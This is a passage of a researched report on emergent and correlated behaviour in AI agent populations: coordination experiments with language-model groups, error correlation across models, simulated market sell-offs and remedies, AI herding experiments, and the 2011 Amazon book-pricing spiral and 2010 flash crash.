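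- In the *theory of mind* condition, named after the ability to reason about what others think, the agents had characters and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement it.

The macro variable was the group's error, the gap between its total and the target. For each agent, Riedl recorded how far its guess was from an equal share of the target, and sorted the values into high and low. He then compared the scores with those from scrambled records. One method swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. The other moved short blocks of rounds in time, which disrupts coordination that depends on the order of events.

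Only about 3.5% of the groups had a Psi score that was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from the groups taken together. Many had slightly positive scores, and in every condition a joint test showed that this was very unlikely to be chance (p below 10⁻¹⁶). After Riedl removed trends over time and subtracted the typical score of the scrambled records, the median score was about 0.07 bits, while the group's error could carry at most about 1 bit. An investigator with the logs of only one such group could not have told whether it was coordinating.

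A second test, which did not need a macro variable, measured how much synergy two agents' current guesses carry about both agents' next guesses, and took the median over all pairs. About 32% of groups were individually significant on this test: 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas and 18% with theory of mind.

The prompts changed how the groups coordinated. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, with some always guessing high and others low, and the theory of mind instruction strengthened these roles. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only when that instruction was included. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the coordination was mostly between pairs.

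The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that agents need enough redundancy to work toward the same goal and enough synergy to contribute different things. His estimate of how much the theory of mind prompt helped by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

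Riedl repeated the analysis in many ways, and the results held up better in some versions than in others. Psi stayed above its baseline when he sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, when he used other methods to correct for small samples, and when he subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only follow the midpoint strategy. When he used only the first ten rounds to make long and short games comparable, Psi was significant only in the theory of mind condition (p = 0.028).

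The pairwise test is less reliable. If two agents ignore each other and each repeats its own last move, their current moves carry 2 bits about their next moves, 1 from each agent. The minimum rule counts 1 bit as redundant, so the equations assign the other to synergy, even though the agents are independent. Williams and Beer's original measure, which Riedl used for his main results, has the same flaw. His scrambling and removal of trends partly guard against it. In the strictest version of the test, which used three levels and the simulated agents as a baseline, synergy was not significant overall (p = 0.95) and was significant only in the theory of mind condition (p = 0.025).

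Results varied across four other models, each tested with 100 groups per condition. Groups of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of their games and showed little sign of emergence on Psi. Llama 3.1 70B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 won between 51% and 75%, and most of their tests were positive. Qwen3 agents often noticed that the group was swinging back and forth, but reasoned in circles about what the others might do and never gave an answer. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it.

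The experiment is good evidence that language models can coordinate through a shared signal alone, and that a sentence in a prompt can change how they do it. This matters outside the game because agents with different owners often affect one another only through such signals, such as prices. But Riedl used a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour, and did not test whether ten agents do better than one. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may coordinate more readily.

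### Whether claims of emergence need such a test

Researchers use "synergy" to describe a team that outscores its members, components inside one model that work in combination, and a person who does better with an AI's help. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or even properly dispute them. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

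Riedl and Rosas accept that an analyst can sometimes identify synergy by ruling out the other three kinds of information instead of calculating the full decomposition. In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people answered questions alone and with an AI's help. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so that improvement cannot come from knowledge that only the AI had. On the hardest of these questions, the people also knew little alone, so little of the information could be redundant. Riedl and Rosas conclude that most of what remains is synergy.

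They also consider that the AI may only have reminded people of things they already knew. They count this as synergy too, because the knowledge appeared only when person and AI worked together. That fits the definition, but it means a good reminder counts the same as a joint discovery.

Critics might argue that simpler measures are good enough. Riedl and Rosas accept that these are useful, and value the decomposition mainly because it specifies what each of them captures. Critics might also argue that attention heads in a model, teams of agents and human-AI pairs have too little in common for one measure to suit them all. Riedl and Rosas say the test will be whether the common framework makes correct predictions.

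Such a requirement would improve on the usual practice of citing a high team score, but it draws the boundary of emergence in a different place from the definition based on interaction. By that definition, the second wave of selling among copies that watch the price is emergent. Yet the copies all have the same information, and Riedl and Rosas state that clones can provide only redundancy. Feedback among similar agents, one of the main worries about AI in markets, could therefore fail their test. Synergy is good evidence of one important kind of emergence, but its absence does not show that a population is safe.

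### What the calculations demand

The full decomposition quickly becomes impossible to compute as sources are added. It has 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) presents a faster method that can handle the 7,579 terms for five sources in under a minute on a laptop. Six sources give about 7.8 million terms, and a table of coefficients would grow from less than 400 kilobytes for five sources to more than 400 gigabytes for six.

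Analysts of larger systems have to simplify, whether by using Psi, examining pairs and triplets, or merging the parts into a few groups. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) took the last approach to measure emergence inside single AI agents, splitting 64 artificial neurons into two halves and averaging each half. Each of these shortcuts can miss patterns. For example, if three agents preserve their joint parity, an analyst who examines only pairs will not detect it.

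However much computing power is available, the analyst must still choose what counts as a part, which macro variable to follow and how far ahead to predict. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine these choices, and recommend reporting at least one alternative for each. A computer can search for a macro variable with a high Psi, but a high value is easy to obtain, since even the stubborn agents who never interact produce one. For a regulator, the choice also depends on what could go wrong. For example, the average price may not show whether anyone is still willing to buy.

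The analyst also needs data on every part, over a long enough period. Ten agents with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint states, and a short record will contain only a fraction of them. Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. Psi needs less data because it is calculated one part at a time, but it still requires a log from each. If one of the two parity-keeping agents belongs to another company, the remaining log looks like a series of coin tosses. With clones, an observer can predict what all ten will do from any one log. Synergy is therefore the first thing an observer misses when records are incomplete, and the records are mostly held by separate companies.

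### Early-warning signs

Some methods need only a record of the system's overall behavior. A tipping point is a threshold at which a system shifts abruptly from one state to another. As a system slowly approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in variance, which measures how widely a quantity fluctuates, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before.

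A small model shows why both rise. Let *x* be the gap between a price and its usual level. Each hour the market keeps a fraction *a* of the gap, and a new random shock arrives:

*x*(next hour) = *a* × *x*(now) + shock

The autocorrelation from one hour to the next is *a*. If the shocks are independent with variance 1, the variance of the gap settles at the *v* that satisfies *v* = *a*²*v* + 1, so *v* = 1/(1 − *a*²). When *a* reaches 1, nothing pulls the price back.

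| Fraction of the gap kept each hour (*a*) | Variance of the gap | Hours to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

Most of the increase comes at the very end, when there may be little time left to act. The warning can come even later in systems with many interacting quantities. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses three simple systems of this kind and finds that the usual indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point, even though the mechanism of tipping is the same.

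The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near. If the shocks in the model double in size while *a* stays at 0.5, the variance rises to 5.3, just as it does when *a* rises to 0.9. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because it stays at 0.5 in the first. An analyst who uses variance alone, as in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026), needs another way to rule out larger shocks. Autocorrelation can also rise without a tipping point nearby if successive shocks become correlated, as when news of one event leaks out over several hours.

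Even a good alarm will give mostly false warnings if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose one month in 200 precedes a market collapse, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those months and in 5% of all others. In 1,000 months, the alarm would catch 4 of the 5 dangerous ones but also go off in about 50 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 14 would be real, so the right response is probably to look more closely rather than halt trading.

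Some collapses come without warning signs. The method assumes that conditions drift slowly towards the threshold. When a company updates the model behind a million agents, conditions change suddenly, and there may be no gradual loss of stability to detect. A large enough shock can also make a stable system collapse. Incomplete data is another problem that researchers are working on. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (2026), for example, addresses it for the point at which separate parts start to synchronize. None of these papers tests the warning signs on a population of AI agents.

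### Simulation as a measuring tool

A simulation removes the main obstacle to measuring emergence because it gives the researcher a complete record of every part. It also allows experiments that are impossible in a real market. A researcher can run the agents alone and then together, replace half of them with a different model, or cut the link through which they see the price, while keeping everything else the same. These experiments provide direct evidence about causes, which Psi cannot provide from records alone. Simulations are also useful for checking the measures. Riedl and Rosas advise analysts to try their software first on artificial systems with known synergy and redundancy.

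Simulations can also show that something is possible, and roughly how often it happens under the stated assumptions. If no crash occurs in 300 independent runs of a simulated market, the chance of a crash in any one run is probably below 1%. That figure applies to a real market only if the simulated agents resemble the real ones in the ways that matter and the researcher has included the right outside events.

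The resemblance between a simulation and a real system is hard to judge, because a simulation can reproduce the visible pattern and still get the relations among the parts wrong. Sas and colleagues expected similar scores for a loose simulated flock of birds and a school of fish, because both had ten members and looked alike. The original Psi was 0.63 for the simulated birds but about zero for the fish, whose movements had much more in common with one another.

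If one language model plays every trader or voter in a simulation, the participants will share its habits, and the researcher may mistake that similarity for a property of markets or electorates. Using several models helps, but the mixture should match the one in the real population, which changes with each new model release. The most convincing simulations make predictions that researchers can check against real records, preferably ones that weren't used to build the simulation.

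## When many AI systems make the same choice

Real customers who use separate agents built on the same model can end up acting as alike as the traders in a single-model simulation. This algorithmic monoculture can do harm even if the agents never affect one another. If ten thousand such agents sell in response to the same headline, their combined sale is not emergent, but it is far larger than it would be if they had decided independently.

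### Why errors stop cancelling

Suppose *N* agents each decide how much of a share to buy or sell. Each decision has variance *s*², and any two decisions have correlation *r*. The variance of their total contains *s*² once for each agent and *r* × *s*² once for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

Variance of the average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

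As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the first stays the same. With *s* = 1 and 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01 if the decisions are independent and about 0.5 if *r* is 0.25. Adding a million more agents would hardly change the 0.5. The average of a large group varies as much as the average of 1/*r* independent decision-makers would, which in this case is four.

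Each user's own record looks the same in both cases, because each agent's decisions vary just as much and it makes just as many mistakes. The correlation appears only when someone compares records from different users, so a company will not find it by testing its own agent, however thoroughly.

Correlation is often harmless. Good thermometers, for example, agree because they measure the same temperature. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore split a trader's action into a response to real mispricing and a remainder. They apply the formula only to the remainder, because that is the part that should cancel out.

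### From one algorithm to many similar models

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each user had before. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues then studied outcome homogenisation, in which the same person gets the same result everywhere. Suppose each of three employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three reject her in 0.8% of cases. If they switch to one shared algorithm that errs 10% of the time, each employer makes half as many errors, but all three reject her in 10% of cases.

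Bommasani's group also suggested that separate models would make similar errors if they shared components, such as training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

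Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the common safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

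They also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm is hiring for the same job and interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. If all the firms shared a single model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview.

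Monoculture did benefit some applicants, however. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, so a firm whose first choice went elsewhere made another offer. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate.

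### How much correlation is too much

A figure such as 60% means little without a good estimate of how often independent models would agree. Assuming that models choose among wrong answers at random makes that estimate too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each, two independent solvers who both err will agree 54% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that estimated monoculture can nearly disappear depending on what the analyst counts as independence and which models and questions are included. Errors caused by a tempting wrong answer still coincide, but switching to another model may not prevent them.

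The choice of baseline matters even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes, and notes that the models may have seen some of the answers in training. But the raw correlations don't establish that the three models forecast in similar ways, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If yes and no are equally common, two people who independently write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points will have errors that correlate at about 0.86.

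Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by first removing each model's response to the true value. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, so the correlation between models was roughly one half. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found that sharing a provider made no significant difference. But they had only 21 pairs to compare, and each model appears in six of them.

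In their simulated market, such correlation was dangerous when all the agents received the same false information. With accurate information, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. Every agent then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly reflects obedience to instructions, but it is still a fair test of what happens when one false source reaches everybody.

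### Household savings in the hands of a few models

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that finance normally relies on trouble staying within one institution, so that the others can absorb the loss. If many institutions depend on the same AI system, one fault hits all of them at once. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tried to quantify this for household wealth by simulating clients who each have an agent that reads the market, picks investments, checks risk and trades.

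The simulation uses daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. For the market shares of AI providers, Kohli took worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.66. From Ross and colleagues he took a correlation of 0.48 between different models, and he assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from their clients' individual circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

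*r* = (1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

The first term in the second bracket is what all models share, and the second is what agents on the same model also share. Since 1/0.49 is about 2.0, millions of clients hold views that vary like those of two independent investors. This is Kohli's "monoculture floor". Among business customers, providers' shares are more even, and the equivalent number of independent investors rises to 2.7. Even if every client had a different provider, the number would be only 3.5, because of what all models share.

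In the simulation, automatic risk rules were the main cause of market-wide selling. Half the agents cut their holdings when the market became more volatile, and 30% halved theirs after a 15% loss. Both rules protect a client, but millions of accounts can trigger them at the same time. Shared views mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's, which crowded investors into the same stocks but left the total invested much the same.

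Selling under such rules can set off more selling. If a 1% fall triggers enough selling to push prices down another 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, and the total fall approaches 2%. The total is the initial fall multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the ratio of each fall to the one before. At *k* = 0.8 the multiplier is 5, and at *k* = 1 the selling has no limit. Because *k* rises with the agents' share of the market, in theory it reaches 1 at some critical share. Kohli found no such share between 1% and 15% in the full simulation, where doubling a sale less than doubles its effect on the price.

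His main measure of danger is the size of the five-day fall caused by agents, taken at the level exceeded in only one five-day period in a hundred. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. An otherwise identical adviser that reviewed each client once a month caused falls only about half to two-thirds as large. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

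Kohli also added the agents to simulations of past crises. At 10% of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought again before the bottom.

Concentration mattered most when a provider failed. Five days of false pessimism lowered prices by 1.05% if it affected the dominant provider, compared with 0.19% for one of ten equal providers. If it affected every provider, prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of market shares.

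### What reduced the selling

To forecast large sell-offs, Kohli built a fragility index from quantities that a regulator could observe or estimate:

Fragility index = 10,000 × price impact × market volatility × √(variability of agents' total trading) ÷ (1 − *k*)

He generated 240 artificial economies with widely varying settings, measured the index in the first half of each and compared it with the worst falls in the second half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the correlation of their views explained 12% and provider concentration explained none. Removing the feedback term, 1 − *k*, made no difference to accuracy, because *k* was small in most of the economies. He tested the index only on variants of the model that produced it, so it may do worse in a real market.

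Kohli then tried several remedies with agents at 5% of the market. The table shows how each one changed the one-in-a-hundred fall and clients' risk-adjusted annual return.

| Remedy | Change in the fall | Change in clients' return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% | +0.03 |
| Raising the personal part of agents' views from 40% to 80% | +6% | +0.41 |
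| Adding strong random noise to each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | −52% | −0.02 |
| Capping agents' trading on days of heavy flow | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

The noise backfired because agents kept trading on it, at more than ten times the normal rate. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, while slower trading worked best for rules that respond to losses. The combined remedy cut the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, but it did not reliably benefit clients.

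The conclusion that model diversity does little for the whole market depends on how Kohli set up the agents. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the risk rules work the same way whichever provider a client uses. If a popular model advised all its users to leave the stock market, the result would resemble the test with false pessimism, where the provider's size mattered a great deal. The simulation also leaves out bargain hunters, who might buy when the agents sell, and professional traders, who might sell before the agents do.

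### Measuring correlation without sharing client data

No single platform can calculate *r*, because it sees only its own clients, and platforms cannot hand over their clients' trades. Kohli's solution uses only a total. Each platform converts every client's net trade to a common scale, on which the average is 0 and the variance is 1, and adds up the results. A cryptographic technique called secure aggregation combines the platforms' sums without revealing any of them. If *S* is the combined total, then

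Average of *S*² = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1) × *r*

For 10,000 clients, the average of *S*² is 10,000 if they trade independently and about 25 million if *r* is 0.25. A regulator can calculate *r* from the average without seeing any client's account.

The system adds random noise so that nobody can infer a single client's trades from changes in the total. The amount of noise depends on how much one client can affect the total, not on the number of clients, so the noise matters less as the population grows. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the typical error in the effective number of investors was 0.2%. The same noise interfered more with the daily cap on trading, triggering it on many quiet days unless there were about a million clients. The total also doesn't show why clients traded alike, because a shared model, a shared risk rule and important news can all produce the same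 *r*.

### AI traders and human herds

The best-known evidence against the fear of AI herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), in which the US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and all earlier trades, and states what they would do after a good clue and after a bad one. A trader herds by joining the majority regardless of the clue.

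In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the clue is always profitable. In the second, the price adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro and averaged the results. The breakdown of human decisions comes from an update of the study by Hansen and Lee (2026).

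| Share of decisions | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one clue, do not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the clue | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – of which herding | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Do not trade whatever the clue | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
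| Trade against both clues | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded, and the professionals rarely did. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from people who either refused to trade or bet against the crowd.

The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders. In one round of the second version, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good clue and 30 after a bad one, as if no one else had traded. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee used a prompt that explained when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. An investment firm would have good reason to give its agents similar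 guidance.

*r* can also be high when herding is low. Two traders who each follow a private clue make choices with a correlation of 0.16, because the clues are independent, imperfect hints about the same value. If both received and followed the same clue, the correlation would be 1, but neither would be herding by Hansen and Lee's definition. Hansen and Lee state that monoculture was not the focus of their study. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the study at a conference, pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public. He also asked whether people still trade as they did before 2009, and whether AI companies had trained their models not to herd.

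In one variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the clues so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Every decision by Claude 3.5 was then wrong, while Claude 3.7 behaved as before. In a monoculture, such as a firm using a thousand copies of Claude 3.5 as traders, every copy would have made the same mistake without imitating the others.

Judging the overall risk therefore requires comparing the correlation among people's trades, from all causes, with the correlation among the trades of the agents that replace them. Human herding is only one cause, so using it as the baseline shows only whether AI removes that source of correlation. Research on AI traders has not yet made the full comparison. Ross and colleagues, for example, simulated a market in which the random traders were independent by design, unlike real investors.

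Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how AI investors behave. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a simulated market of AI traders reproduced human-like tendencies and familiar market patterns. In a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. The language models' expectations differed, which made their decisions less coordinated and harder to predict. Simple Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund might default.

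### Whether copies of one model differ enough

Users can make copies of a model differ by giving them different instructions, tools or data. The earlier "Artificial Hivemind" study reported that neither prompts nor random sampling could stop models from giving similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, finding that prompts reliably produce more varied text. In *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity between different models' answers was above 0.7, but it fell when each model first invented a character suited to the question.

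Wording agents' prompts differently does not guarantee that they will decide differently. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as people driven partly by greed and fear, and others to act as professional traders or robo-advisers. The personas changed how often the agents declined to trade, but none of them herded, and at least 89% of decisions followed the clue fully or in part. The agents told to be greedy and fearful followed it most often. They did not use their personas in their explanations.

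Differences between agents can also fade once they talk to each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) used fairly small models to run 25 agents with different personas, which discussed contested topics for ten rounds. It compared each group with the same agents working alone to separate the effect of the conversation from that of the shared model. The groups lost more diversity than the solo agents and ended with more extreme views. In 53 runs, every agent that took a position ended on the same side.

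Private data probably does more to make agents differ, since the agents in the Federal Reserve experiment relied heavily on their own clues. But if Kohli's other figures stayed the same, clients' individual circumstances would have to account for about 88% of the variation in agents' views for millions of clients to behave like even ten independent investors. A client's age and savings may also affect how much an agent invests without changing its opinion of the market. Some tools, such as access to a client's accounts, make agents differ, while others, such as a search engine that returns the same articles to everyone, make them more alike.

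Investigators could settle much of this with trading records. Economists already have measures of how much investors buy and sell the same shares at the same time, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no study that had applied them to agents in live markets.

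## When AI systems react to one another in markets

Similar agents can all sell at once without reacting to one another. Agents with quite different rules can also produce an extreme result if each one's output is the other's input. In April 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to more than $23 million by repeatedly reacting to each other's prices.

### Two rules and a $23 million book

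The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the price and worked out the cause, which he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new one. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook needed a margin because it had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order.

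Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives both prices on the day Eisen's laboratory found them. Applying the two pricing rules in turn gives the other prices.

| Round | profnath's price ($ million) | bordeebook's price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.730 | 2.198 |
| 1 | 2.194 | 2.788 |
| 2 | 2.783 | 3.537 |
| 3 | 3.531 | 4.486 |
| 10 | 18.652 | 23.699 |

The calculation closely matches what Eisen saw, including the peak on 18 April. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which quotes CNN, he had been watching since 8 April, so ten rounds took about ten days.

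Each round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. In general, if one seller charges *a* times the other's price and the other charges *b* times the first's, prices grow without limit when *a* × *b* is above 1 and shrink towards zero when it is below 1. Given profnath's rule, any markup above 0.17% by its rival would have made prices keep rising. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25% instead, the product would have been 0.953, and prices would have halved about every two weeks.

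Each program would have passed a test on its own. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program charges $99.83 and bordeebook's charges $127.06, and both prices stay there. The spiral arises only when the two programs interact, so it is emergent by the wider definition. It is not emergent by Bedau's strict one, because it can be predicted with a line of algebra.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had stepped in, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The episode did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. In financial markets, many firms have to trade at whatever the current price is, and their own safety rules respond to it.

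### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5–6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000 at the time.

Traders were already nervous. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reported that buyers had been disappearing. Standing orders to buy covered about 100,000 E-minis at the start of the day but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Traders could easily have missed the decline, because the number of orders close to the current price had stayed steady.

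At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report as saying that each minute the company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it finished.

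A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can create feedback. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell those contracts to one another, volume rises and the program sells faster, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling at first, as did long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold the matching shares and funds, which passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had shrunk to about 1,000 contracts. The Dow Jones index had lost roughly 1,000 points.

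At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

The strangest share prices came while the E-mini was already recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Fox and colleagues, 2015, quoted in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at the 23% discount would have met the selling.

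The buyers had withdrawn for sensible reasons. In interviews, trading firms told the SEC that prices were moving too fast and that they were reaching their own limits on risk and losses. They also could not tell whether their screens showed faulty data, which they couldn't trade on, or a real crash, which many wanted to stay out of. Each firm that stopped trading protected itself but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

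Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading during the crash, although slower market makers did. Together, these two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell. An investigator looking for a malfunctioning high-frequency program might have found nothing unusual, because the programs traded as they did on days when no one was selling so much so quickly.

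### Reconstructing five minutes

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They issued preliminary findings on 18 May and a full explanation on 30 September, almost five months after the events, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, and the CFTC assembled its records in a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own data formats, and a dedicated SEC team needed until mid-August to combine the records in one database. More than twenty staff also held long interviews, up to four a day. Market experts told them that reconstructing events to the millisecond was impossible, so they mostly worked minute by minute. Berman said that a single audit trail of all orders, which the SEC had just proposed, would have saved months.

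The official account became more complicated in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the conditions behind the crash. He had used spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

Sarao later admitted the allegations. On the day of the crash, his program ran for more than four hours and kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best price by moving them whenever the market moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. The court ordered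 him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors asked her not to give him more jail time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship with later prices. They think the official explanation, a nervous market and one very large seller, is sufficient. Sarao admitted contributing to an imbalance, but that doesn't show that he caused the crash.

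Aldrich and colleagues also found that published reports of trades in a major S&P 500 fund began to run late as the crash started, a delay the official account had not given much weight. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the late reports began to carry a warning label. The delay may have frightened traders away, or it may simply have been a result of heavy trading. Berman's interviews point towards the second explanation, since most of the firms that normally supplied buy and sell orders used faster private data feeds.

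Researchers may never be able to settle the cause completely. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers don't have the code of the programs that were active that day and cannot rerun the afternoon without Sarao or Waddell & Reed. If some programs did watch distant sell orders, Sarao's could have mattered after all.

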